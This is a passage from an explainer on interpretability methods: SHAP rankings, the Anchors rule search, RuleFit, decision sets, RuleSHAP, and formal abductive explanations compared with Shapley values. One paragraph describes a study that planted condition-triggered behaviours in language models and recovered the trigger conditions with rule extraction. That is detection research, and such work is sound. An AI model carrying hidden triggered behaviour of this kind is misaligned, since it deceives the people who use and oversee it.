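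The standard SHAP software averages the absolute values of the weights and ranks the features by the result. This keeps positive and negative weights from canceling but discards their signs. The term 3x₁x₂ then gives feature 1 the same score as the additive term 1.5x₁.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied how developers use these rankings. They first interviewed ten people with experience of explanation tools, all of whom used such rankings in their work. Seven of them then examined a model in two notebooks. For four participants, the model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and for the other three it predicted the risk of death. The first notebook contained SHAP's usual plots and its ranking by average absolute weight. The second added rankings by three other measures:

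- the range, which is the feature's highest weight minus its lowest
- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile of its weights minus the 5th
- the share of instances in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute weights.

The ranking of features depended considerably on the choice of measure. In the income model, capital loss came eighth by average absolute weight but second by range, because a few people had exceptionally large losses. Capital gain had a higher average than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

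Five of the seven participants used disagreements between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One participant, looking into a feature ranked highly by the top-three measure, found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because of missing or mistyped values. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, participants also became less certain about their first descriptions of the model, but they worried about the time needed to compare four rankings.

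The study was small. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. The study also didn't test whether the revised descriptions were more accurate. The extra rankings show that a feature's weight varies, but they don't separate variation caused by interactions from variation caused by the feature's own value.

### When an average of zero is misleading

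Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that under marginal masking, a model can use a feature whose average absolute weight is zero. Take the model x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and data in which the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Feature 1 has a weight of 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when x₂ is 0, and reduces it by 1 when x₂ is 1. The weights are zero because the calculation includes the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data and happen to cancel the effect.

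Feature 1 always equals feature 2 in this data, so it could be considered redundant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore constructed a stronger example, with data on a ring. The output depends on feature 1 even among points that occur in the data, but the feature's weight is still zero at all of them. They had to choose the outputs off the ring deliberately to get these zero weights, so exact cancellation is probably rare in practice.

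Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the weights. Shuffling breaks the correlations, so the calculation includes combinations of values missing from the original data. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute weight on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model on that distribution with a mean squared error below d²ε. This guarantee is only useful when the average is very small. With 10 features and an average of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative for outputs between 0 and 1.

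### When weights are enough

Mathematically, Shapley values divide up a prediction rather than forecast how it would change. In the example of the sum and the product, (1, 1) is a reasonable way to divide the prediction of 2 in both cases. But people do use the weights as forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

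A user who knows that the model is additive can make some forecasts from the weights. With baseline masking, a feature's weight in such a model equals how much the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value, whatever the values of the other features. With weights from enough instances, the user can also plot the feature's contribution across its whole range and predict the effect of any other change to it. But a single list of weights cannot show that the model is additive, because the sum and the product produce the same list.

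A user study by Tan and colleagues also supports using additive explanations in practice. Machine-learning practitioners used them successfully for various tasks, although explanations that included interactions tended to match the models more accurately.

The strongest mathematical defence concerns the weights at all possible inputs. Although the sum and the product give feature 1 the same weight at (1, 1), its weight at other inputs is x₁ for the sum and x₁x₂ for the product. When the features are independent, the formula that Bordt and von Luxburg give for the Shapley value makes it possible to recover every interaction of feature 1 from its weights alone:

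1. Fix x₁ and average feature 1's weight over all the other features. Every pure interaction averages to zero, which leaves the main effect f₁.
2. Fix x₁ and x₂ and average over the rest. The result is f₁ + ½f₁₂.
3. Subtract f₁ and double what remains to get the interaction f₁₂.
4. Continue in the same way with larger groups, multiplying by the number of features in the group.

For 3x₁x₂, where feature 1's weight is 1.5x₁x₂, the first average is 0 and the second is 1.5x₁x₂. Doubling this gives back 3x₁x₂.

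With marginal masking, a similar conclusion holds even for correlated features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's weight is zero at every combination of the features' values, the model ignores that feature at those combinations. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives the weights for the difference between the two models. So if two models give feature 1 the same weight at every combination, the difference between them doesn't depend on feature 1.

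This defence needs weights for a very large number of inputs, including combinations that may never occur in the data. Each list of weights also adds up to the prediction minus a constant, so anyone with that constant and all the lists already has the model's prediction for every input.

One list of weights is therefore not enough to explain the difference when the user doesn't already know that the model is additive or otherwise simple. The list doesn't determine which features interact, or what the output would be if a feature changed. Comparing two lists can reveal that a feature interacts, as in the previous section, but usually doesn't identify which features it interacts with.

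## How does an if-then rule say when an explanation applies?

An if-then rule pairs a prediction with a list of conditions, and it applies only to inputs that meet all of them. For the neural network that classified "not bad" as positive, Ribeiro and colleagues found the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, predict positive". A reader can see that this rule doesn't cover a sentence with "not good", because "bad" is missing. LIME's positive weight for "not" came with no such conditions.

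A rule like this describes only part of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues also used simple rules to explain parts of a complex program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. If "play" follows a word such as "a" or "the", the program labels it a noun, and if "play" follows a pronoun, the program labels it a verb.

### From aLIME to Anchors

In a workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed such rules under the name aLIME, for "anchor LIME". One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts $50,000 or less, whatever the other features are. They called this kind of rule an anchor because it holds the prediction in place while the other features change.

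Anchors can also reveal faults. For a system that answers questions about pictures, one anchor for a particular picture was the single word "What". The system answered "banana" to about 95% of questions about that picture that contained the word, including "What is the ground made of?"

The 2016 method searches for the shortest rule that is precise enough, since short rules tend to cover more inputs. The 2018 version, Anchors, searches for the rule that covers the most inputs. It also needs fewer queries to compare rules and can recover from a poor choice early in the search.

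### Precision and coverage

Let x be the instance, f a model that returns a class, and A a rule that x satisfies. Let z be a random variant of x. Then

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies A ),

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A ).

The user sets a precision threshold τ, usually 0.95. Anchors then looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach τ. It estimates each rule's precision from samples and requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the rule reaches τ, where δ is 0.05 by default. Sampling can miss exceptions to the rule, so ruling them out would require a proof.

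Both quantities depend on how the variants are made. For tables, Anchors draws whole rows from a dataset and fixes only the features the rule mentions. For images, it keeps some patches and superimposes a different picture on the rest. For texts, the 2018 paper replaced words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the released software instead replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder, with probability ½. For many text models, this amounts to deleting the word.

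### How the search works

1. Start with the empty rule, which covers every variant.
2. Extend the current rules by one condition each, trying every condition that the instance meets. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only reduce coverage.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing variants that satisfy it and querying the model. Keep the B most precise candidates (10 by default).
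4. For each of these, draw more variants if necessary, until it is clear whether the precision is above τ. If it is, the rule is an anchor. Store it if its coverage is the highest so far.
5. Return to step 2 with the rules kept in step 3. When no candidates remain, output the stored anchor.

Keeping several candidates is known as beam search. A search that kept only one could not undo an unlucky first choice.

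Estimating precision takes most of the queries. To save queries, Ribeiro and colleagues used KL-LUCB, a method from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013). In a bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown chances of winning and tries to find the best ones in few plays. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and each play draws one variant that satisfies the rule. The play wins if the model makes the same prediction for the variant as for the original.

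KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It therefore uses few queries on clearly poor rules. It stops when the first rule's lower limit is no more than 0.1 below the second's upper limit. With a probability of at least 95%, the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's.

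"KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how poorly a true precision of q fits an observed one of p. After N samples, the interval contains every q for which N × d(p, q) is at most some threshold. In KL-UCB, a related algorithm that Kaufmann presents in *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, the threshold is the logarithm of the number of plays so far.

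These intervals become narrow when p is close to 1, which suits a search for precise rules. For a single test at 95% confidence, the threshold is ln 20, or about 3. If every sampled variant gets the original prediction, 59 samples are enough to raise the lower limit above 0.95. The 2016 method used Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends only on the number of samples. With a Hoeffding bound, the same test needs 600 samples.

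### The search on "not bad"

We can turn the toy sentiment score, g − b + 2nb − 2ng, into a classifier by calling a text positive when it scores above 0 and negative otherwise. "The film is not bad" scores 1, so it is positive. Suppose the search removes each word outside the rule with probability ½, as the default software in effect does. The score doesn't depend on "the", "film" or "is", so we can work out every precision exactly.

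| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | ¼ | 1 |
| "film" | ¼ | ½ |
| "not" | ½ | ½ |
| "bad" | ½ | ½ |
| "not" and "film" | ½ | ¼ |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | ¼ |

With the empty rule, a variant is positive only if it keeps both "not" and "bad". Fixing either word doubles the precision, while fixing "film" does not change it. In the second round, fixing "not" and "bad" together raises the precision to 1. The search returns this rule because it is the only two-word rule that passes the threshold, and longer rules would cover less. The Shapley values for the same text were 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", so they did not show that "bad" mattered.

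"The film is not good" scores −1, so it is negative. Three of the four combinations of "not" and "good" are negative, so the empty rule has a precision of ¾. Fixing "good" lowers the precision to ½, while fixing "not" raises it from ¾ to 1, because the text scores −1 with "good" and 0 without it. The search therefore returns "if 'not' is present, predict negative", which is wrong for "not bad". A reader who applied the rule there would make the same kind of mistake that LIME's weights can lead to.

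This happens because the search makes variants by deleting words. Deleting words from "The film is not good" never produces "not bad", so the search has no evidence against the shorter rule. The replacement method in the 2018 paper could turn "good" into "bad", which would reveal the problem. The rule for "not bad" has a similar problem, because a text that contains "not", "bad" and "good" scores 0 and is negative. If 10% of real texts with "not" and "bad" also contain "good", the rule's precision on real texts is at most 90%, although its calculated precision is 100%.

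The two rules also conflict, since they give opposite predictions for "not bad". Ribeiro and colleagues considered conflicts possible but unlikely, because each rule is precise. They suggested alerting the user to any conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Their argument is sound for tables, because every rule's precision is measured on the same data. If two conflicting rules each cover 10% of the data with 95% precision, at most 1% of the data can fall under both, since at least one rule is wrong on every such row. For texts, each rule's precision is measured on variants of a different sentence, so the overlap has no such limit.

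### Simulated comparisons with LIME

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on the adult-income data and on data about hospital patients, where the model predicted whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days, later or never. For each dataset, they trained 400 boosted trees, produced explanations on one part of the data and tested them on another. They assumed that a user would apply a LIME explanation to every instance within a certain distance, and they varied that distance. Anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which has more features, so distance is a poorer measure of similarity.

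Ribeiro and colleagues also selected the two anchors that together covered the most instances. These rules covered 65% of the input space for the income model and 81% for the hospital model, with high precision. A complex model can therefore behave simply across most of its inputs. They acknowledge that this simple behaviour made both datasets favourable to anchors.

The 2018 experiments used three datasets: adult income, re-arrest after release from prison, and failed loans. The models were trained on versions with equal numbers from each class. The next table shows averages over many explanations, in per cent. "LIME, always applied" refers to a simulated user who applies each LIME explanation to every test instance. "LIME, matched" refers to a simulated user who predicts only when the explanation gives a probability above a cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the average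 precision equalled that of anchors.

| Data and model | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME, always applied | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
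| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision columns favour anchors because the simulated anchor user makes no prediction for most instances, while the LIME user makes one for all of them. The coverage columns are a fairer comparison, with LIME ahead in five rows and anchors in four. However, the LIME cut-offs used to match precision ranged from 67% to 91% and were chosen by looking at the test data, so a real user could not have found them. The main advantage of anchors in this experiment is that the user knows where each explanation applies, and in a user study people predicted models' behaviour more precisely with anchors.

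A single anchor covers few instances on average, about 1% for the neural network trained on the re-arrest data. Ribeiro and colleagues covered many more with a collection of anchors, picking them one at a time so that each added as many new instances as possible. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten anchors covered about half of the test set.

### Cases near a boundary

An anchor needs many conditions when almost any change to the instance would reverse the prediction. In one example from the income data, the model predicted a 57% probability that a married blue-collar worker, aged between 29 and 37 with a high school education, earned more than $50,000. The anchor required nine of 12 possible conditions, including his race, his country and a low capital loss. Such a rule applies to very few other people. A user learns little from it except that the case is close, and Ribeiro and colleagues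 suggest that LIME may be more useful here.

Numerical features cause a related problem, because conditions on them use ranges fixed before the search. Suppose a model approves applicants with incomes above 50,000, and one range runs from 40,000 to 60,000. The model approves an applicant with 55,000, but not one with 45,000. If incomes are spread evenly within the range, even a rule with a condition on every feature has a precision of only ½. Lopardo and colleagues mention two remedies. Delaunay and colleagues choose cut-points that separate the classes, and Amoukou and Brunel developed similar rules that work without fixed ranges.

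With suitable ranges, anchors can show where a second feature starts to matter. For one of the loan models, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the anchor for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

### Words that disappear from the rule

An anchor is sufficient for a prediction, but it may leave out other features that support that prediction. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", because that word was enough. LIME gave positive weights to all three, with the highest for "good". A user who saw only the anchor would not learn that "not" and "bad" together also make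 a review positive.

Repeating a word can also remove it from the anchor. Lopardo and Garreau used a second classifier that requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor usually contained both words. When they added a fifth "very", the anchor usually no longer contained that word, although the classifier still required it.

This happens because Anchors removes each copy of a word independently with probability ½. With "good" fixed, the chance of removing all four copies of "very" is 1/16, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.75% and falls below the threshold. With five copies, the chance is 1/32 and the precision rises to 96.9%. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all copies of a word together.

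Anchors can be unstable too, particularly when the model is confident. If the model still classifies a long review as positive after almost any deletion, many single words pass the threshold, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. For logistic models, Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with an equal number of top-ranked words, ranking words by the model's coefficient times the word's rarity. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap was 0.35, where 1 means identical sets. It rose to 0.80 for reviews with a predicted probability below 0.75. The software can also return a word that the model doesn't use. As with LIME, users can check for instability by running the explanation several times.

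### The cost of an anchor

Lopardo and Garreau measured an average of 34 seconds per anchor for IMDB film reviews, with large differences between reviews, and LIME was faster. The time depends mainly on how quickly the model makes a prediction. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that an explanation took 513 seconds on average when the classifier was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

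MAnchors speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations. While it explains an input, it stores an intermediate rule that is still general, with a precision of around 0.8. When a similar enough input arrives, it replaces each feature in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input, such as "best" in one review with "nice" in another. The ordinary search then continues from this rule, adding conditions until the precision is high enough.

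This cut the average time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the search ran 4.6 times faster on one text dataset and 2.9 times faster on another. It ran 1.7 to 2.1 times faster for the other models, which included random forests and an image classifier. Precision hardly changed, because the final check is the same, but the rules for Llama 3 grew from an average of 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The method is most useful for producing many explanations, since building a useful store of rules takes up to about 100 inputs per category.

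### Does a rule with two features mean that they interact?

Anchors explain separate cases, but rules can also be the parts of a complete model. Friedman and Popescu (2008) developed the best-known method of this kind, RuleFit, in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*. It trains several hundred small decision trees and turns every branch into a rule. One of their examples combines being aged 18 to 33, being unmarried and renting a home, which together raise the odds of going to bars and nightclubs. Each rule has the value 1 for people who meet all its conditions and 0 for everyone else. RuleFit then uses the lasso to fit a weighted sum of the rules and the original features:

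F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖ rₖ(x) + Σ bⱼ xⱼ.

The lasso usually sets 80% to 90% of the coefficients to zero. In a test on 100 simulated datasets, RuleFit was about as accurate as the best tree-based methods. Its predictions come from rules that a person can read, though there may still be hundreds of them.

It is tempting to read every rule with several features as an interaction, but Friedman and Popescu warn against this. A model does need rules that contain both features to represent an interaction between them, but different rules can cancel one another's interactions. For example, take two features that are each 0 or 1, and these three rules:

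- if both are 1, add 2
- if only the first is 1, add 1
- if only the second is 1, add 1.

Every rule mentions both features, but the total is x₁ + x₂, which is additive. Friedman and Popescu therefore apply partial dependence to the whole model to find real interactions and to measure their strength.

The same caution applies to anchors, because an anchor can combine words that don't interact in the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score for "great" and 1 for "fine", and calls a review positive if it scores above 1.5. The anchor is "great" and "fine" together, but the words interact only in the yes-or-no output, because of the cut-off. Lopardo and colleagues showed that this is typical of linear text classifiers, for which the anchor search adds influential words until the anchor's precision is high enough.

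An anchor therefore identifies features that are jointly sufficient for the prediction, and these are good candidates for an interaction. If the model provides a score, a few more queries can show whether two words interact in a given text, because the scores with neither word, each word alone and both words give the pure interaction. For "not bad", this was 2. For "great" and "fine", the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction is zero.

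### Sets of rules

Rules can be hard to follow when their order matters. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical example in which the third rule predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a certain level. A reader who looks at that rule alone will misjudge its coverage, because it applies only to people who don't meet the conditions of the first two rules, which concern lung cancer and depression.

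In a decision set, each rule applies independently, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The learning algorithm rewards accuracy and penalises long rules, overlapping rules and large numbers of rules. An input that meets no rule gets a default class, and a tie-breaking method decides when an input meets several rules that disagree. Between 14% and 22% of cases needed the default class or the tie-breaking method, so the rules alone did not determine those predictions. In a user study, people answered questions about a decision set 17% more accurately and 22% faster than questions about a decision list.

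A decision set is a model in its own right, but *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same format to describe an existing model. Its method, MUSE, has two levels of rules. The outer conditions define a region of the input space, and the inner rules describe the model's predictions within it. For example, a doctor might ask how the behaviour of a model that diagnoses depression varies with exercise and smoking. MUSE then defines the regions by these two features and discourages their use in the inner rules. If the inner rules differ between regions, the doctor can see which features change the model's behaviour, though the earlier caution about cut-offs still applies.

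MUSE selects the rules by optimising a weighted sum that rewards agreement with the model's predictions, coverage of many instances, little overlap and few conditions. The user can also limit the number of rules and regions. These goals compete, because a short description of a complicated model is bound to be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues objected to simplified descriptions of whole models because users cannot tell where such a description is accurate. Anchors avoids this problem by leaving most inputs unexplained. A practical compromise would be to report the precision of each MUSE rule separately, as Anchors does for its own rules.

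### RuleSHAP

Two separate methods from 2025, both named RuleSHAP, combine rules with Shapley values. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) presents the one for language models. Researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under set conditions, then tried to recover those conditions as rules. Their method uses SHAP to decide which features to sample and the lasso to discard unnecessary rules. It recovered the exact conditions more often than other rule-extraction methods, and with fewer rules.

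Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) present the other method, which is for medical data, in *Hypothesis-free discovery from epidemiological data by automatic detection and local inference*. They start from a weakness in RuleFit, which measures a feature's importance by dividing each rule's importance equally among the features in that rule.

Suppose a rule adds 1 to the output and has two independent conditions, one that 90% of people meet and one that 10% meet. For a person who meets both, the rule adds 0.91 more than its average of 0.09. RuleFit gives each feature half of this, or 0.455. With marginal masking, the Shapley values are 0.055 for the common condition and 0.855 for the rare one. This split seems more sensible, because meeting the common condition hardly distinguishes the person from others. RuleFit also adds up the absolute sizes of effects, so rules that cancel one another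 can still make a feature look important.

RuleSHAP works as follows.

1. Fit a linear regression, and train a random forest on the part of the outcome that it fails to explain.
2. Train a second forest on artificial outcomes, made by adding random noise to the first forest's predictions. This makes the resulting rules less dependent on accidents in the data.
3. Turn the branches into rules. For each branch, include every combination of its conditions, so that a branch with three conditions produces seven rules.
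4. Fit the rules and the original features in a Bayesian regression that pulls unhelpful coefficients towards zero, especially those of long rules.
5. Calculate each feature's Shapley value for each person, with a 95% credible interval.

The third step reduces the problem that Friedman and Popescu warned about. In a tree, a condition on one feature may appear only below a condition on another, so RuleFit may have to use a rule with both features to represent the effect of only one of them. RuleSHAP can use the simpler rule, and the regression favours it.

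Spadaccini and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated people with ten features, five that affected the outcome and five that were noise. They counted a feature as detected if its credible interval excluded zero for at least one person. RuleSHAP wrongly detected noise features 4.8% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a standard Bayesian tree model and 11.8% for HorseRule, an earlier Bayesian version of RuleFit. It detected the real features 96.8% of the time, slightly less often than the other two. With 50 features, it detected 81.4% of the real ones, compared with about 95% for the other methods, so its protection against false findings comes with more missed features.

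They then applied RuleSHAP to data on 10,000 people from a health study in the Netherlands. For blood pressure, age interacted with ethnicity and sex. For cholesterol, it interacted with blood glucose and body mass index as well. These patterns come from one dataset and may not be causal. For example, people with diabetes may have been less willing to take part, and diabetes becomes more common with age.

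RuleSHAP is also slow. A single fit took about 40 minutes for 300 people, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000. Those runs drew 20,000 samples from the Bayesian model to be safe, and Spadaccini and colleagues expect far fewer would usually be enough.

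## Can a rule be guaranteed, and do feature weights agree with it?

A rule found by Anchors can still have exceptions. Researchers in formal explainability, which applies automated logic to machine-learning models, look for rules that have none. Their basic tool is the abductive explanation, a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature would break the guarantee.

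### All the explanations of "not good"

The toy sentiment classifier has three features, so there are only eight possible inputs. It classifies two of them as positive: the one with only "good" and the one with only "not" and "bad".

"Not" alone does not force the negative prediction for "not good", but two pairs of conditions do:

- "not" is present and "bad" is absent
- "not" and "good" are both present.

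These are the only abductive explanations of "not good". The only abductive explanation of "not bad" requires "not" and "bad" to be present and "good" to be absent. Each anchor for these two texts needed one more condition to guarantee the prediction.

Logicians call these rules prime implicants. An implicant of a class is a combination of conditions that guarantees the class, and it is prime if every condition is necessary for the guarantee. The toy classifier's negative class has six prime implicants, and "not good" satisfies two of them.

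A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to reverse the prediction while all other features stay the same. For "not good", one such set is "not", since removing it leaves "good". The other is "good" and "bad", since replacing "good" with "bad" gives "not bad".

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, we could change the prediction while keeping every feature in the abductive explanation fixed, which would contradict its guarantee. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) traces this duality to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. The duality implies that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. Such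 a feature is relevant to the prediction, and all others are irrelevant.

### How a solver finds an explanation

To find an abductive explanation, a program repeatedly asks whether any input agrees with the instance on a given set of features but gets a different prediction. It first translates the model into logical formulas or linear constraints. A solver then either finds such an input or proves that there is none. The search takes one pass through the features:

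1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input with a different prediction.
3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

One pass is enough because fixing more features cannot break a guarantee. The order in which features are freed affects the result. For "not good", freeing "good" first leads to the explanation with "bad" absent, while freeing "bad" first leads to the one with "good" present.

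This search can be useful even for models made of rules. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a decision tree tests all five features before it reaches a prediction, but two of them are enough to guarantee that prediction. Using the path through the tree as the explanation would include three unnecessary conditions.

### Checking anchors exactly

A solver can also test an anchor by looking for an input that meets its conditions but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this for boosted trees on five datasets. Marques-Silva summarises the results, in per cent of anchors:

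| Data | Has exceptions | Holds, but has unnecessary conditions | Holds and is minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Loans | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Re-arrest | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These figures are compatible with the precision of about 95% or more that Ribeiro and colleagues measured for anchors, although they look much worse. An anchor fails the exact test if there is a single exception among all possible combinations of values, even if the rule is right for nearly everyone in the data.

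Some exceptions may also be combinations of feature values that never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and reports less negative results when the solver excludes inputs that contradict patterns found in the data. He also cites a study that counted the exceptions and found a significant chance of a wrong prediction. An anchor can still summarise typical behaviour well, but it is not safe to use as a guarantee.

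### When an irrelevant feature has the largest weight

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that irrelevant features should have zero weight and relevant features should have nonzero weight. Shapley values violate both requirements for one of their classifiers, which has three binary features and outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. All eight inputs are equally likely, so marginal and conditional masking give the same Shapley values.

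| Instance | Output | Abductive explanations | Shapley values of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

At (1, 0, 1), feature 3 is irrelevant because the model ignores it when x₁ is 1. It still has a weight of 1/8, because the calculation includes inputs with x₁ = 0, where x₃ decides the output.

At (1, 1, 1), feature 1 is relevant but has a weight of zero. If only feature 2 is known, adding feature 1 raises the average output from ¾ to 1. If only feature 3 is known, adding feature 1 lowers the average from ¾ to ½. These changes cancel, and in the other orders adding feature 1 doesn't change the average.

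*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest weight. The model has four binary features and outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and changing any one of them makes it 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the others each have −0.120. Its value is positive because the output is always 0 when x₁ is 1, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

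To find out how common such cases are, they examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, at every input.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero weight | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute weight than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a weight of zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute weight | 1.9% |

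The shares are much lower for individual instances. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of instances and has the largest weight in about 0.16%. Most of these functions do not resemble trained models, but the problem can also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that one can construct examples of each mismatch for any number of features above two or three.

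It also occurs in trained models. For decision trees trained on six public datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the dataset. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), they found the same problem in two published decision trees, affecting 151 of 768 instances for one that diagnoses meningitis and 82 of 486 for one that predicts whether a fruit is ripe.

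These results all concern exact Shapley values, and the standard software adds further errors. On the six datasets, its feature ranking matched the exact one in only 113 of 3,200 instances. A perfect match is a strict test for models with up to ten features, but about 30% of the instances had more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

### Do the counterexamples refute Shapley values?

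One reply is that relevance and Shapley values describe different things. Relevance concerns what can guarantee or reverse a particular prediction, while a Shapley value measures how a feature's value changes the average output.

The meningitis tree shows why someone might want both. For one patient, the tree predicts the disease, and either of two pairs of features guarantees that prediction: age and area of residence, or age and the absence of vomiting. The patient has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. Their absence is irrelevant because the tree would make the same prediction with them. But petechiae alone would be enough for the tree to predict the disease, so their absence counts against it and has a weight of −0.143. Area and vomiting are relevant but have weights of only 0.045. A doctor may well want to know that the tree predicted the disease despite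 a missing symptom, and the abductive explanations leave this out.

In the four-feature example, too, the value of x₁ affects how easily the prediction could change, even though feature 1 is irrelevant at the original instance. Changing one feature is enough to reverse the output at (0, 0, 0, 0), but reversing it at (1, 0, 0, 0) takes two changes, one of them to feature 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They doubt that the weights in their examples could have any meaning that would not mislead people. They also quote a claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for explanation, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The mathematical property covers only features that add nothing to any set of other features, and the irrelevant features in these examples add something to some sets. The criticism is still fair when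 people read a ranking of Shapley values as a list of what was decisive for one prediction.

They also argue that irrelevant features never appear in minimal adversarial examples, which are inputs that reverse the prediction with a minimal set of changes. But the set of features changed in such an input is the same thing as a contrastive explanation, so this argument makes the definition of relevance more intuitive without providing independent evidence for it.

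In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may be irrelevant because the model ignores it, either everywhere or only near one instance. It may also be irrelevant because it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, because removing it does not reduce the best achievable accuracy, or because changing it in the real world has no effect on the outcome. They advise comparing methods only when the methods are known to target the same meaning. By this standard, the counterexamples show that Shapley values are a poor test of abductive relevance, but not that they fail to measure average effects.

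### Changing the value function

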